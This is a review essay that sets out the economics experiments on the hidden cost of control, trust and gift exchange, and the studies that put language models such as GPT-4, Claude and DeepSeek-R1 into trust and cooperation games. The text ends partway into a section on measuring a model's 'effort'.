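# Hidden costs of control and trust games with language models as subjects

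## The human experiments on control, trust and gift exchange

Some people give less to a partner who restricts their choices than to one who leaves them free. Economists call the partner's loss the hidden cost of control. Researchers now have language models play the same kinds of games, which raises the question of whether restriction also makes a model less cooperative. If it does, the cause could be the human writing the model learned from, or merely the wording of the instructions.

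A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To use one as an experimental subject, a researcher writes the rules of a game into the prompt (the text the model receives), asks for a decision and records the number in the reply. The researcher usually repeats this many times because the same prompt can produce different replies. The human subjects earned real money, whereas the model's points can't be exchanged for anything. Nobody has yet published a run of the original control experiment on language models, so for now models and people have to be compared using related games, which requires a clear account of what people did in all of them.

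### The control game

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, designed the experiment that gave the effect its name. Two players who never learn each other's identity take the roles of principal and agent. The agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to hand over. The principal starts with nothing and lives off whatever the agent transfers. Each point costs the agent one and brings the principal two, so for a transfer of x points the payoffs are:

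- agent: 120 − x
- principal: 2x

The principal moves first and either leaves the agent free or imposes a minimum transfer. A free agent can choose anything from 0 to 120, while a controlled agent must choose at least the minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the treatment (one version of an experiment, with its own group of subjects), and the principal could not change it. The agent learns what the principal did and then picks x.

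A transfer of 40 leaves both players with 80. An agent who cares only about money transfers nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. A principal who expects such agents should therefore always control, but many agents did not behave this way.

When the principal could impose a minimum transfer of 5 points, free agents transferred 25.1 points on average and controlled agents 12.2. *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013), which compares these figures with its own, reports that control raised the share of agents giving 5 points or less from about 20% to about 50%. With a minimum of 10, control lowered the mean transfer from 23 to 17.5. With a minimum of 20, controlled agents still gave a little less, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The principal receives double the transfer, so imposing the minimum of 5 cut the average principal's income from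 about 50 points to about 24. Most principals seem to have expected this, and left their agents free when the available minimum was low.

Falk and Kosfeld collected most of these choices with the strategy method, in which each agent stated what he or she would transfer if controlled and if left free, before knowing which would happen. Researchers can therefore observe control aversion, the tendency to give less when controlled, in a single person and not only as a difference between two groups. The result also held when agents simply responded to what their principal had actually done, which addresses the concern that asking both questions together might prompt people to give different answers.

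In another treatment that is important for interpreting the results, Falk and Kosfeld had some pairs play with a minimum set by the rules of the game rather than by the principal. Agents gave clearly more under this minimum than under the same minimum chosen by a principal, even though their options were identical in both cases.

### Why a low minimum can hurt and a high one can pay

Control does two things at once. It lifts the transfers of people who would have given less than the minimum, and it may lower the transfers of people who would have given more. Write f for what an agent gives when free and c for what the same agent gives when controlled. Then, averaged over all agents,

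change in mean transfer = (average of the increases, c − f where c is larger) − (average of the decreases, f − c where f is larger).

The average decrease is the hidden cost of control. The principal does not necessarily end up worse off, because the increases may offset the decreases.

Ten invented agents show how this works. Three of them would freely give nothing and seven would freely give 30.

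| | Left free | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three selfish agents gives | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Each of the seven generous agents gives | 30 | 15 | 22 |
| Mean transfer | 21 | 12 | 21.4 |
| Raised minimum, per agent | – | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| Lost voluntary transfer, per agent | – | −10.5 | −5.6 |

Averaged over all ten agents, a minimum of 5 gains the principal 1.5 points from the three selfish agents and loses 10.5 from the seven generous ones. A minimum of 20 gains 6 points and loses 5.6, so the principal comes out 0.4 points ahead. The generous agents give less under both minimums, but a principal who compared only the mean of 21 without control to the mean of 21.4 with a minimum of 20 would miss their reaction.

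Part of the difference between the columns is purely arithmetic, because a higher minimum leaves less room to retaliate. Someone who would give 30 points without a minimum can cut that by up to 25 under a minimum of 5, but by only 10 under a minimum of 20.

In the original experiment, about a fifth of the free agents gave 5 points or less, so raising all of them to the minimum of 5 could add at most about one point to the mean. Yet the mean fell by 12.9 points under control. Control must therefore have reduced voluntary giving by around 13 or 14 points per agent, more than half of what free agents gave.

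### Distrust and unkind intentions

Falk and Kosfeld asked the agents how they felt about being controlled. Most of those who had cut their transfers said they took it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy, even though the minimum of 5 ruled out only the lowest transfers. According to the distrust explanation, a principal who imposes a minimum reveals that she expects little, so an agent who might have wanted to live up to a better opinion no longer has one to live up to. In a related explanation by the economist Dirk Sliwka, the agent infers from the principal's belief that she needs a restriction that perhaps most agents are selfish and giving little is normal.

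The rival explanation is that agents judge whether the principal meant well, and return kindness for kindness and unkindness for unkindness. Ferdinand von Siemens formalized this in *Intention-based reciprocity and the hidden costs of control* (2013). In his model, agents differ and the principal cannot tell them apart. Leaving an agent free is generous because some agents would take advantage of it, so the principal is taking a risk for the agent's benefit. Controlling the agent means refusing to take that risk.

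The two accounts are hard to tell apart with the control game alone, because the principal's decision to control both conveys information and gives offence. Both fit the treatment with the externally fixed minimum, since a limit the principal did not choose is evidence of neither the principal's opinion nor ill will. That treatment does count against the simpler idea that people just dislike having fewer options, because agents should then have resented the minimum no matter who set it.

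### What happened when others repeated it

Other researchers have found the agents' reaction fairly reliably. They have had much more trouble finding the net loss to the principal.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment with several groups of students. According to Kessler and Leider's summary, control lowered what the principal received in some groups and raised it in others. Principals received significantly less under control in only one of three experiments played for money, and only when the minimum was relatively weak. Schnedler and Vadovic also saw agents react against control, but average effort was slightly higher with control than without it. In each case, a good number of agents gave more than the minimum when free and only the minimum when controlled. The loss from these agents did not outweigh the gain from the selfish ones, because there were too few of them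 or they had not given enough when free.

A repetition by Hagemann produced a statistically insignificant drop of 5.3 points, close to the 5.5 points in the matching original treatment. The original had 72 agents and Hagemann had 30 per treatment, so her experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. A bigger problem for the original interpretation is her finding that free agents gave more when the instructions described the principal as able to "force" a transfer than when they used "constrain" or neutral language. Hagemann concluded that the original result was an experimenter demand effect, meaning that subjects infer from the wording what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly. One wording effect in small groups doesn't settle that, but it does show that a single verb can change how much free agents give, which is the baseline for measuring the effect of control.

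Kessler and Leider tried to find out when control backfires. They ran 464 subjects through a version of the game with the same payoffs and a minimum of 4. Each subject played 20 rounds, with partners and roles changing at random. Before learning their roles, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the agent would transfer 40, the amount that leaves both with 80. This was meant to create a norm of generous giving in some pairs and not in others.

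They conclude that control harms the principal only when four conditions all hold. A norm of high giving must already exist. One player must impose the restriction alone, and only on the other player. The minimum must be too low to extract much by itself. The agent must rarely use control when acting as principal.

Among pairs without an agreement, between 64% and 75% of uncontrolled agents transferred 4 points or less. Control could hardly reduce such small transfers, and in the basic version it raised transfers by about 3.5 points. Pairs with an agreement behaved like the original subjects. Under control, their mean transfer fell from 28.9 to 23.7, the share giving exactly 40 fell from 56% to 41%, and the share giving 4 or less rose from 26% to 38%.

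For the condition about who restricts whom, Kessler and Leider varied how the minimum came about. These are the results for pairs with an agreement:

| Version | How the restriction arises | Mean transfer without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The principal restricts a known agent | 28.9 and 23.7 |
| Unknown agent | Before roles are known, one player may restrict the other, in case the other becomes the agent | 31.9 and 22.8 |
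| Mutual minimum | Before roles are known, one player may restrict whoever becomes the agent | 2.3 lower with it, not significant |
| Consent | The restriction applies to whoever becomes the agent, if both players ask for it | 19.8 and 22.2 |

The most informative comparison is between "unknown agent" and "mutual minimum". In both versions, one player decides alone whether to restrict, before the roles are known. The only difference is that in "mutual minimum" the restriction also binds the player who imposes it. Most of the resentment then disappears. Both the distrust account and the unkindness account are consistent with this, since a rule you also impose on yourself is hardly an insult to the other person.

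The consent row compares rounds in which the *other* player asked for the restriction with rounds in which that player did not. The low figure of 19.8 partly reflects annoyance at a refusal. Agents who had asked for a restriction themselves, and whose partner had not, gave about 5.6 points less. When neither player asked, the mean was about 27, much like the other versions. So some of the apparent benefit of control by consent comes from agents giving less to partners who declined to be restricted.

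In extra sessions with 94 subjects, the minimum was raised from 4 to 10, and the loss from control was no longer statistically significant. Among pairs with an agreement, agents gave 29.5 without control and 28.2 with it. Agents still reacted to control, and the share giving exactly 40 fell from 57% to 46%. But 29% of uncontrolled agents had been giving 10 or less, and raising them to 10 made up for most of the loss, as with the invented agents above.

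Subjects who seldom imposed control as principals cut their transfers by about 4.5 points when they were controlled themselves. Those who imposed it often hardly reacted, with an estimated change of 0.2 points. This difference could arise because people who resent control learn over the rounds not to use it on others. To test this, Kessler and Leider sorted subjects by their first decision as principal and looked only at later rounds. They found the same pattern.

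The evidence for the four conditions is uneven. The fall in the baseline mean is borderline significant (p-values of 0.10 and 0.06, depending on how the data are grouped), and the shifts in the shares of very low and very high transfers are more convincing. The agreement's role is also unclear, because it creates a norm but is a promise as well. A principal who imposes a minimum right after the agent has promised 40 is doubting the agent's word, which is probably a sharper insult than anything in the original game.

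Still, the norm explanation fits the failed replications well. Kessler and Leider also ran a treatment without the agreement, which made the game close to the original. Agents gave 16.4 points without control and 14.9 with it, a difference that was not significant. In the original experiment, agents gave 25.1 without control. Subjects who give little when free cannot show much control aversion, however they feel about being controlled, and this applies to any new kind of subject.

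### The trust game and the gift-exchange game

Two older games measure the voluntary cooperation that control can damage. Neither contains a restriction in its basic form.

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. A trustor receives some money, say 10 dollars, and sends any part of it, s, to a trustee. The experimenter triples s, and the trustee decides how much, r, to send back. The trustor ends with 10 − s + r, and the trustee with 3s − r plus any starting money. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and a trustor who expects this sends nothing. People typically send around half, and trustees on average return roughly what the trustor sent, so trustors about break even. Trustees vary widely, with some keeping everything and others splitting evenly. The trustee corresponds to the agent in the control game, because nobody can force the trustee to be generous.

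In the gift-exchange game the principal is an employer who offers a wage, and the agent is a worker who takes it or leaves it and then chooses how hard to work. No contract enforces the effort. Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, ran eight experiments of this kind with 500 students in Switzerland. Effort e runs from 1 to 20, each unit is worth 35 to the principal, and the agent pays 7 for each unit above the first. With a wage w the payoffs are:

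- principal: 35e − w
- agent: w − (7e − 7)

If the agent rejects the contract, both get nothing. A purely selfish agent picks an effort of 1 at any wage, so the principal should offer next to nothing, and they share a surplus of 35, compared with 567 at full effort.

In one-shot play, with a new partner each time, the average wage offer was about 80 and the average effort 3.7, well above the selfish prediction but far below full effort. These averages again combine two kinds of behaviour. Many agents chose the minimum effort, and they did so more often when wages were lower. Among the rest, an extra 100 in wages went with roughly 3.5 more units of effort. Gächter and colleagues found nearly the same slope after 30 rounds as in the first ten, so agents kept reciprocating as they gained experience. Where the same two people stayed together, wages averaged 257 and effort 13.3. That extra effort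 is partly self-interested, because an agent who satisfies a good employer in one round can expect a good wage in the next.

When an agent reciprocates, an extra 100 in wages brings 3.5 more units of effort, worth about 120 to the principal. Across all agents, however, the higher wages often cost more than they bring in. In the one-shot games of Gächter and colleagues, principals earned about 5 per contract offer on average and agents about 81. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, report the same from a market of seven principals and ten agents. Some agents responded strongly to high wages, others did the minimum whatever they were paid, and principals who paid well lost money overall. Principals learned this only slowly, and their offers gradually fell.

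Bartling and colleagues also ran a version in which the promised wage did not bind the principal. Principals promised high wages but paid very little, and soon even the reciprocal agents stopped responding to generous promises with effort.

### Restriction, monitoring and incentives

Experiments on crowding out, in which outside pressure weakens voluntary motivation, use several kinds of pressure. A restriction removes options. For example, the agent in the control game cannot give 3 when the minimum is 5. Monitoring leaves all the options open but lets the principal find out which one the agent chose. An incentive, such as a fine or a bonus, also leaves the options open but changes their payoffs. All three can convey distrust. They differ in how much they achieve with an agent who has no goodwill to lose, which determines how easily they can backfire overall.

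Monitoring mostly increases effort. In *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, Dickinson and Villeval (2004) had subjects do a real task in the laboratory while principals decided how closely to watch them. Principals did not trust their agents enough to refrain from monitoring, and most agents worked harder under it. Monitoring crowded out motivation only above a certain intensity, and this effect depended on the personal link between principal and agent and on the agents' concern for how the two divided the proceeds. This is nearly the reverse of the control game, where the mildest restriction did the most harm. A weak minimum extracts very little from a selfish agent, while even moderate monitoring can discipline one, so monitoring produces larger gains to offset its hidden cost.

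To study incentives, Gächter and colleagues let some principals add a fine for falling short of a stated effort, or an equivalent bonus for reaching it. An agent who cares only about money will supply the stated effort if the fine or bonus is at least as large as the cost of that effort. The largest fine or bonus was 80, enough to enforce an effort of 12 (cost 77) but not 13 (cost 84), so the principal still depended on goodwill for any effort above 12.

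Subjects who started with fines or bonuses worked at an average effort of 6.3, against 4.5 for subjects who had only a wage. When the contract set the fine or bonus high enough to make the stated effort worthwhile, agents supplied no voluntary effort beyond that level. After the experimenters removed the incentives, effort dropped to 1.8, while subjects who had never had incentives were still at 4.2. Among pairs who stayed together, effort after the incentives ended was 12.6, against 16.9 for pairs who had only ever received a wage.

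Most of the drop came from the principals. After a period of fines and bonuses they offered lower wages, by about 67 in one-shot play and about 114 in lasting pairs, and agents responded to the lower wages in the usual way. Some agents also changed their behavior. In one-shot play, those who had started with incentives were more likely to do the bare minimum at a given wage, but among agents who gave more than the minimum, the link between wage and effort was unchanged. An experiment in which the researcher sets the wage and varies only the contract's history would therefore measure only the agents' share of the effect. Many experiments that put a language model in the agent's role fix the other player's moves in this way.

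## Language models in the trust game

The trustee's repayment in the trust game corresponds to the agent's transfer in the control game. Repayment therefore indicates better than the trustor's transfer how much voluntary cooperation a principal could lose by restricting a model. However, researchers have more often put the model in the trustor's role.

### GPT-4 and the 53 personas

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI models from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4, along with several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna, which anyone can download. All the models date from 2022 or 2023. Each model played a trustor with $10, and the trustee received three times the amount sent. Persona prompts told the model to answer as one of 53 people described by GPT-4, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Each persona gave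 one answer.

Before naming an amount, the model had to write out the persona's beliefs, desires and intentions. One GPT-4 persona expressed a strong belief in the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, noted that he knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. Xie and colleagues take this match between reasons and amounts as evidence that the amounts are not random. That seems right, but ruling out randomness is a weak result, because a model that has just written cautious reasons will usually go on to name a cautious amount.

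GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average, and people in an earlier experiment sent $6.0. These averages are hard to interpret because a trustor who sends money may hope to get some back, be generous or enjoy gambling. Xie and colleagues used variants of the game to separate these motives.

In the dictator game the trustee cannot return anything, so whatever the trustor sends is a gift. People sent $3.6 in this version and GPT-4 sent $6.3. The prospect of repayment therefore added $2.4 to what people sent, or 40% of their transfer in the trust game, and $0.6 to what GPT-4 sent, or about 9%. The difference for GPT-4 just reached significance (p = 0.05 on a one-tailed test), and Xie and colleagues interpret it as human-like anticipation of repayment. It is in the same direction as the human difference, but GPT-4 sent most of the money even when it could not be repaid.

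To study risk, they gave the trustor a choice between $10 for each player and a gamble on the other player. With probability p the other player would cooperate and both would get $15. Otherwise the trustor would get $8 and the other player $22. A trustor interested only in average earnings should take the gamble when

15p + 8(1 − p) > 10, that is, when p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

In a companion version with the same probabilities and payoffs, chance alone decided the outcome. More GPT-4 personas took the gamble as p rose, along a curve close to the human one, while Vicuna-13b's choices hardly changed with p. In a third comparison, where the chance of success was 46%, 54% of people were willing to rely on another person and 29% on a lottery. For GPT-4, the figures were 72% and 21%.

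In each comparison Xie and colleagues made, GPT-4's behavior changed in the same direction as people's, but the sizes of the effects often differed widely. GPT-4's preference for a person over a lottery was twice as large as the human one, and its response to the prospect of repayment was a quarter as large. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that GPT-4 shows "high behavioral alignment" with human trust.

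The researchers compared trustees with people only in the repeated game, where 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas played several rounds. They looked for three patterns common among human pairs: the trustee returns more than the trustor sent, the share returned stays roughly stable from round to round, and the amounts do not fluctuate sharply. The first two patterns each appeared in 14 of the GPT-4 pairs and the third in all 16. Among 16 GPT-3.5 pairs, the counts were 10, 9 and 7. These patterns are weak evidence that trustees were responding to the trustor, because a trustee who mechanically returned half of everything received would produce the first two, and the third as well if the trustor was steady.

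In another test, Xie and colleagues added the sentence "you must not trust the other player" to the prompt. Most models then sent less, and text-davinci-003 cut its transfer by $1.26. Only a few, including GPT-4, also sent more when told they must trust the other player. These instructions are a kind of control, but they come from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas the principal in the control game is another player who has something to gain and whom the agent can resent for imposing control.

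### Trustors without a persona, and trustors with a goal

When a prompt gives a model a persona, it is unclear whether the trust belongs to the model or to the persona. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues therefore also ran the game without personas in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025). Between November 2023 and January 2024, they typed the game into the public chat pages of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini). Both players started with 12 points. The trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the amount sent was tripled. In the one-shot game, all three models and the human subjects sent about half their points.

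The samples are weaker than they look. Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 one-shot games for each model and persona setting, but they had the model play itself 30 times per request, so the games are not independent. The human data came from 82 women who had taken part in an experiment on testosterone. Their choices varied about twice as much as any one model's, as one would expect when comparing 82 people with repeated answers from a single model.

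None of these models stood to gain or lose anything. Ou and colleagues cite trust-game trials by Johnson and Obradovich (2024) in which language models did respond to actual incentives.

The goal written into the prompt has a much larger effect on trustors. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) had models play ten rounds as the trustor against a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled amount. The prompt described the model as helpful, profit-maximizing or risk-seeking. In each round the model received the number of rounds remaining and the trustee's average return so far.

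A trustor given $10 per round could end up with at most $100 against a trustee who returned nothing, $150 against one who returned half and $300 against one who returned everything. The table shows the share of each maximum that the models earned when instructed to maximize profit.

| Model | Trustee returns 0% | Trustee returns 50% | Trustee returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
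| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A trustor who never sends anything ends every game with $100, which is 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33 of the maximum possible against the three trustees. o1-mini earned exactly these shares. It sent nothing, so the trustee had nothing to return, and the model got no information about whether the trustee was generous. The same was almost true of o3-mini. But when the prompt described o3-mini as helpful, it earned at least 92% of the maximum against all three trustees. When the prompt described it as risk-seeking, it sent everything to a trustee who returned nothing and finished with zero.

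Li and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with early signs of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. In the printed excerpt, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning begins with the conclusion that a profit-maximizer should send nothing, then turns to the option of testing the trustee with a small amount. The excerpt from o1-mini describes the game as "one-shot", although it had ten rounds, and ends at the textbook solution of sending nothing. A simpler explanation is that the term "profit-maximizing" led the OpenAI models to give the standard answer to a familiar exercise. Under either explanation, an experimenter who tells a model in the agent's role to maximize profit may find that it transfers nothing voluntarily, which leaves nothing for control to crowd out.

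*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) compared trust games with asking a model directly whether it trusts its partner. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. It tried to build trust between two copies of the same model through friendly small talk, prewritten conversations or a standing instruction that described a trusting relationship. The trustor then received either an 18-item questionnaire, developed for human couples, or one of 36 investment games. Without any trust-building, the three models invested between 58% and 79% of a $10 budget. With $100,000 at stake, the range was 33% to 75%, so at least one model invested a much smaller share.

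Across 24 specific ways of building trust, Buyl and colleagues correlated the change in questionnaire answers with the change in money invested. All nine correlations were negative, ranging from −0.04 to −0.54. Six were no stronger than −0.14, and the other three all involved the $1,000 games. This is better evidence that prompts which raised stated trust had little effect on investment than that they reduced it. The correlations compare prompts, so they do not show that a model with high stated trust invests less than one with low stated trust.

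This matters for studies of control because Falk and Kosfeld relied partly on what agents told them about feeling distrusted. A model's complaints about a minimum transfer, or lack of them, could easily fail to match whether it gives less.

### How much models pay back

In the study by Ou and colleagues, models and people behaved similarly as trustors but differently as trustees. In the one-shot game, human trustees returned an average of 17% of the points they held. The models returned more, from about 23% for Claude to 32% for ChatGPT-4. A trustee starts with 12 points and receives triple what the trustor sends, so a trustee who is sent 8 points holds 36 and must return 22% of them for the trustor to break even. That trustor would lose points at the human average rate and would get back between 11 and 12 points at ChatGPT-4's.

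In the first round of a six-round game with the same partner, the models no longer all differed from people in the same direction. People returned 34%, ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, and Bard and Claude returned between 17% and 21%. For people, a generous first repayment is partly an investment in the next five rounds. Bard and Claude were less generous than people in this round, although they had been more generous than people to a stranger they would never meet again.

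Telling the models to play as a selfish or an unselfish person changed repayments even more. As selfish trustees in the one-shot game, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and Bard returned 17%. As unselfish trustees, the three returned between 37% and 50%. Across the whole study, switching the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as large an effect on the amounts sent and returned as switching the model did.

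Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, used a simpler game that reveals more about how a model reacts to its partner. One of the four researchers is Michael Kosfeld, who co-designed the control game. In their sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first mover cooperates or defects, and the second mover sees this and then does the same. The payoffs in points are:

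| First mover | Second mover | First mover earns | Second mover earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 30 | 30 |
| cooperates | defects | 5 | 50 |
| defects | cooperates | 50 | 5 |
| defects | defects | 10 | 10 |

The second mover's position is like the trustee's, because she always earns more by defecting. Using the strategy method, Bauer and colleagues asked the model in a single prompt for its choice as first mover, its response as second mover to each possible choice by the first mover, and its estimate of how likely a human second mover would be to cooperate. They ran the prompt 200 times on GPT-3.5 in June 2023 and 200 times on GPT-4 in August 2023, without giving the models a goal to pursue. They compared the answers with those of people in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

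After a cooperative first move, 47% of people cooperated, against 65% of GPT-3.5 runs and 93% of GPT-4 runs. After a defection, only 16% of people still cooperated. GPT-3.5 did so in 69.5% of runs and GPT-4 in 68.5%. Because each run contained both answers, Bauer and colleagues could also sort them into complete rules of behaviour:

| Second mover's rule | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
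| Always cooperates | 9% | 35.5% | 64% |
| Does what the first mover did | 38% | 29.5% | 29% |
| Does the opposite | 6% | 34% | 4.5% |
| Never cooperates | 47% | 1% | 2.5% |

GPT-3.5 was slightly more likely to cooperate after the other player defected than after the other player cooperated, so on average it did not reciprocate. GPT-4 did reciprocate, but much of its cooperation did not depend on what the other player had done.

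Defection by the first mover is probably the closest these experiments come to control. A first mover who defects refuses to take a risk on the other player, which is how von Siemens describes a principal who imposes a minimum. Most people defected in response, but more than two thirds of the GPT-4 runs did not.

The payoffs make forgiveness unusually cheap, however. Cooperating after a defection costs the second mover 5 points and brings the first mover 40. In the control game each point given up brings the principal only two. Bauer and colleagues use a standard model of social preferences in which a player puts some weight on the other's payoff, with a weight ρ when the player is ahead and σ when behind. After a cooperative first move, cooperating beats defecting if

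30 ≥ 50(1 − ρ) + 5ρ, so ρ must be at least 4/9.

After a defection the condition is

5(1 − σ) + 50σ ≥ 10, so σ must be at least 1/9.

A player who puts only a ninth as much weight on the other's payoff as on their own will therefore let a defection pass. The same player might well reduce a transfer in the control game, where they give up more for each point the principal receives.

With suitable weights, this preference model accounts for 97% of GPT-4's combined choices and expectations, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's and 79% of people's. Bauer and colleagues conclude that GPT's cooperation is at least as rational as people's, in the sense that its choices consistently serve one goal. Two results weaken this conclusion. The same procedure accounts for 72.5% of randomly generated answers, so the baseline is high. And nearly two thirds of GPT-4's runs consisted of cooperation in every position, which the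 preference model fits perfectly, so GPT-4 would look very consistent just by giving the same answer almost every time.

Both models also overestimated people. GPT-4 put the chance of a human cooperating after a defection at 59%, when the actual rate was 16%.

Newer models seem to be less optimistic. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured how much repayment 20 models expect from a trustee they know nothing about. They ran the tests between November 2025 and January 2026 and included GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast, the most recent models in any of these studies. None of the studies tested a model released in 2026.

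Yan and colleagues measured each model's expectation indirectly, using a method borrowed from research on human learning. They show the model the repayments of five earlier trustees and ask it to predict what share the next one will return. A computer then generates five new repayments at random, using the predicted share as the average, and shows these to the model in a fresh prompt. After many repetitions, the starting numbers no longer affect the predictions, which settle around the expectation the model had before it was shown any repayments.

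The arithmetic behind this is simple if the model combines evidence in the standard statistical way. The five transfers are always $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, which triple to $75 in all. Suppose the model's own expectation is a share m and counts as much as n dollars' worth of evidence. If the last prediction was r, the next one will on average be

(n × m + 75 × r) / (n + 75).

Each step multiplies the distance between r and m by 75/(n + 75). In the meta-analysis of human trust games that Yan and colleagues use for comparison, trustees return 37.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. A model whose expectations had that mean and standard deviation would have an n of about 17, so each step would remove almost a fifth of the remaining distance, and less than 2% would be left after 20 steps. In the experiment, predictions typically stabilized within the first 20 of each chain's 30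 steps. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains per model from nine starting points.

GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast had lower averages than humans. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two peaks, as if there were two kinds of trustee. The averages are more reliable than the shapes of the distributions, because a model that gives its best guess each time will produce answers that vary less than its uncertainty implies.

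These are predictions about other people, and a model could expect little from others while repaying a lot itself. Yan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1's expectations predict its own behavior by showing it one past transaction and then having it choose repayments as a trustee. Its expectations, updated on that transaction, predicted its repayments with a typical error of 11.9 percentage points, compared with 12.7 when they used the human distribution instead. This difference is too small to establish that GPT-4.1 repays what it expects others to repay.

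In a second experiment, the researchers varied the description of the trustor. GPT-4.1 predicted a repayment of about 18% for a trustor who was neither kind nor competent and 20% for one who was only competent. Kindness alone raised the prediction to 34.5%, and both together raised it to about 45%. If a minimum transfer makes a principal look unkind, GPT-4.1 should predict lower transfers under control. But the researchers described the trustor's character in words, whereas an agent in the control game has to infer the principal's character from what the principal does.

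### Repeated play and long histories

A hidden cost of control requires the agent to react to the other player's behaviour, not just to be generous. Ou and colleagues measured this reaction in the trust game by how much more a trustee returned when the trustor had sent more. The table shows the change in the share returned, in percentage points, for each 10-point increase in the share sent. In the second version, a die roll after each round could end the game early.

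| Trustee | Six rounds | Up to six rounds, random end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | not run |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.1 |
| Claude | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bard | 0.3 | −1.5 |

People clearly rewarded trust, but the models barely did. The models' results also changed from one version to the other, so Ou and colleagues regard the occasional signs of reciprocity as noise. The procedure may be part of the reason, because each model played both sides of five complete games within one request, and the trustee never replied to a separate partner.

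In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models had the opposite problem of reacting too strongly to the past. They had two or three copies of a model play one of four games, including a trust game, for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven openly available models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B, and prompted them to aim for the highest long-run total and to reason step by step before each choice. Liu and colleagues varied how many previous rounds appeared in the prompt, from none to 80, and repeated each setting three times.

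With a history of two previous rounds, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time in the trust game. With a history of 80 rounds, it cooperated 9.5% of the time, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length. Each setting had only three repetitions, and with 80-round histories the results for some models differed widely between repetitions.

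Liu and colleagues then kept the prompt just as long but replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history, not just its length, reduces cooperation. They attribute the decline to one defection provoking another, with both remaining in the prompt word for word and influencing later choices. When the models answered without reasoning first, cooperation usually declined more slowly.

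The two studies differ in too many ways to say which feature makes a model responsive. Ou and colleagues used chatbots from 2023 without a stated goal, while Liu and colleagues used mostly later models and gave them a goal and a written record of each player's actions. The long-history result matters for control because a prompt containing the last 80 rounds still includes, in round 81, a restriction imposed in round 1. A model might hardly react to a minimum in a single round but still cooperate much less over a long game, as one withheld transfer leads to another.

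### From repayment to control

A trust game measures how much an agent gives when it is free to choose. Control has a hidden cost when it reduces this voluntary giving. The models from 2023 gave back substantial amounts unless the prompt made them selfish, so a principal could lose some of that by imposing control.

In the experiment of Bauer and colleagues, 47% of people never cooperated as second movers, compared with 2.5% of GPT-4 runs. If GPT-4 were equally generous in the control game, a low minimum transfer would force almost no runs to give more. Any control aversion would then lower the average transfer, without the offsetting gains that hid it in several human replications. If there were no aversion, the average would hardly change.

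The trust game cannot establish whether such aversion exists, even when trustees give back less after a small transfer. A trustee with no money of her own might always return a third of the tripled transfer she receives. She would then return $9 after a transfer of $9 and $3 after a transfer of $3. The smaller repayment could look like punishment of a distrustful partner, but she is following the same rule with less money to share. The control game avoids this confusion because the agent has 120 points whether or not the principal imposes a minimum.

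The prisoner's dilemma has a similar weakness. If the first mover defects, the most the second mover can earn falls from 50 points to 10, so an unfriendly reply may be a response to the lost income as much as to the lack of trust. By contrast, a required minimum of 5 points takes nothing from an agent who would have given more anyway. None of these games places such a restriction on a model.

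## Language models as workers: wages, reciprocity and hidden effort

In the gift-exchange game, the agent supplies effort instead of money. For a person, effort is tiring or boring, or takes time from something else. A language model has no known equivalent of these drawbacks, so experiments on a model's "effort" have to measure something else.

### What counts as effort

Many experiments with people already use a substitute for real effort. In the gift-exchange games of Gächter and colleagues, a worker chooses a number and gives up points for it. As *Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange-Games* (2014) points out, an employee in such a game does no work but makes a gift that reduces their own payoff. Other experiments use real-effort tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table, and measure how well people perform.

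A language model can either name a number for its effort or perform a task. If it names a number, the cost of effort is only stipulated in the prompt. Researchers can check its answer to a task, but nothing indicates that a right answer takes the model more effort than a wrong one.

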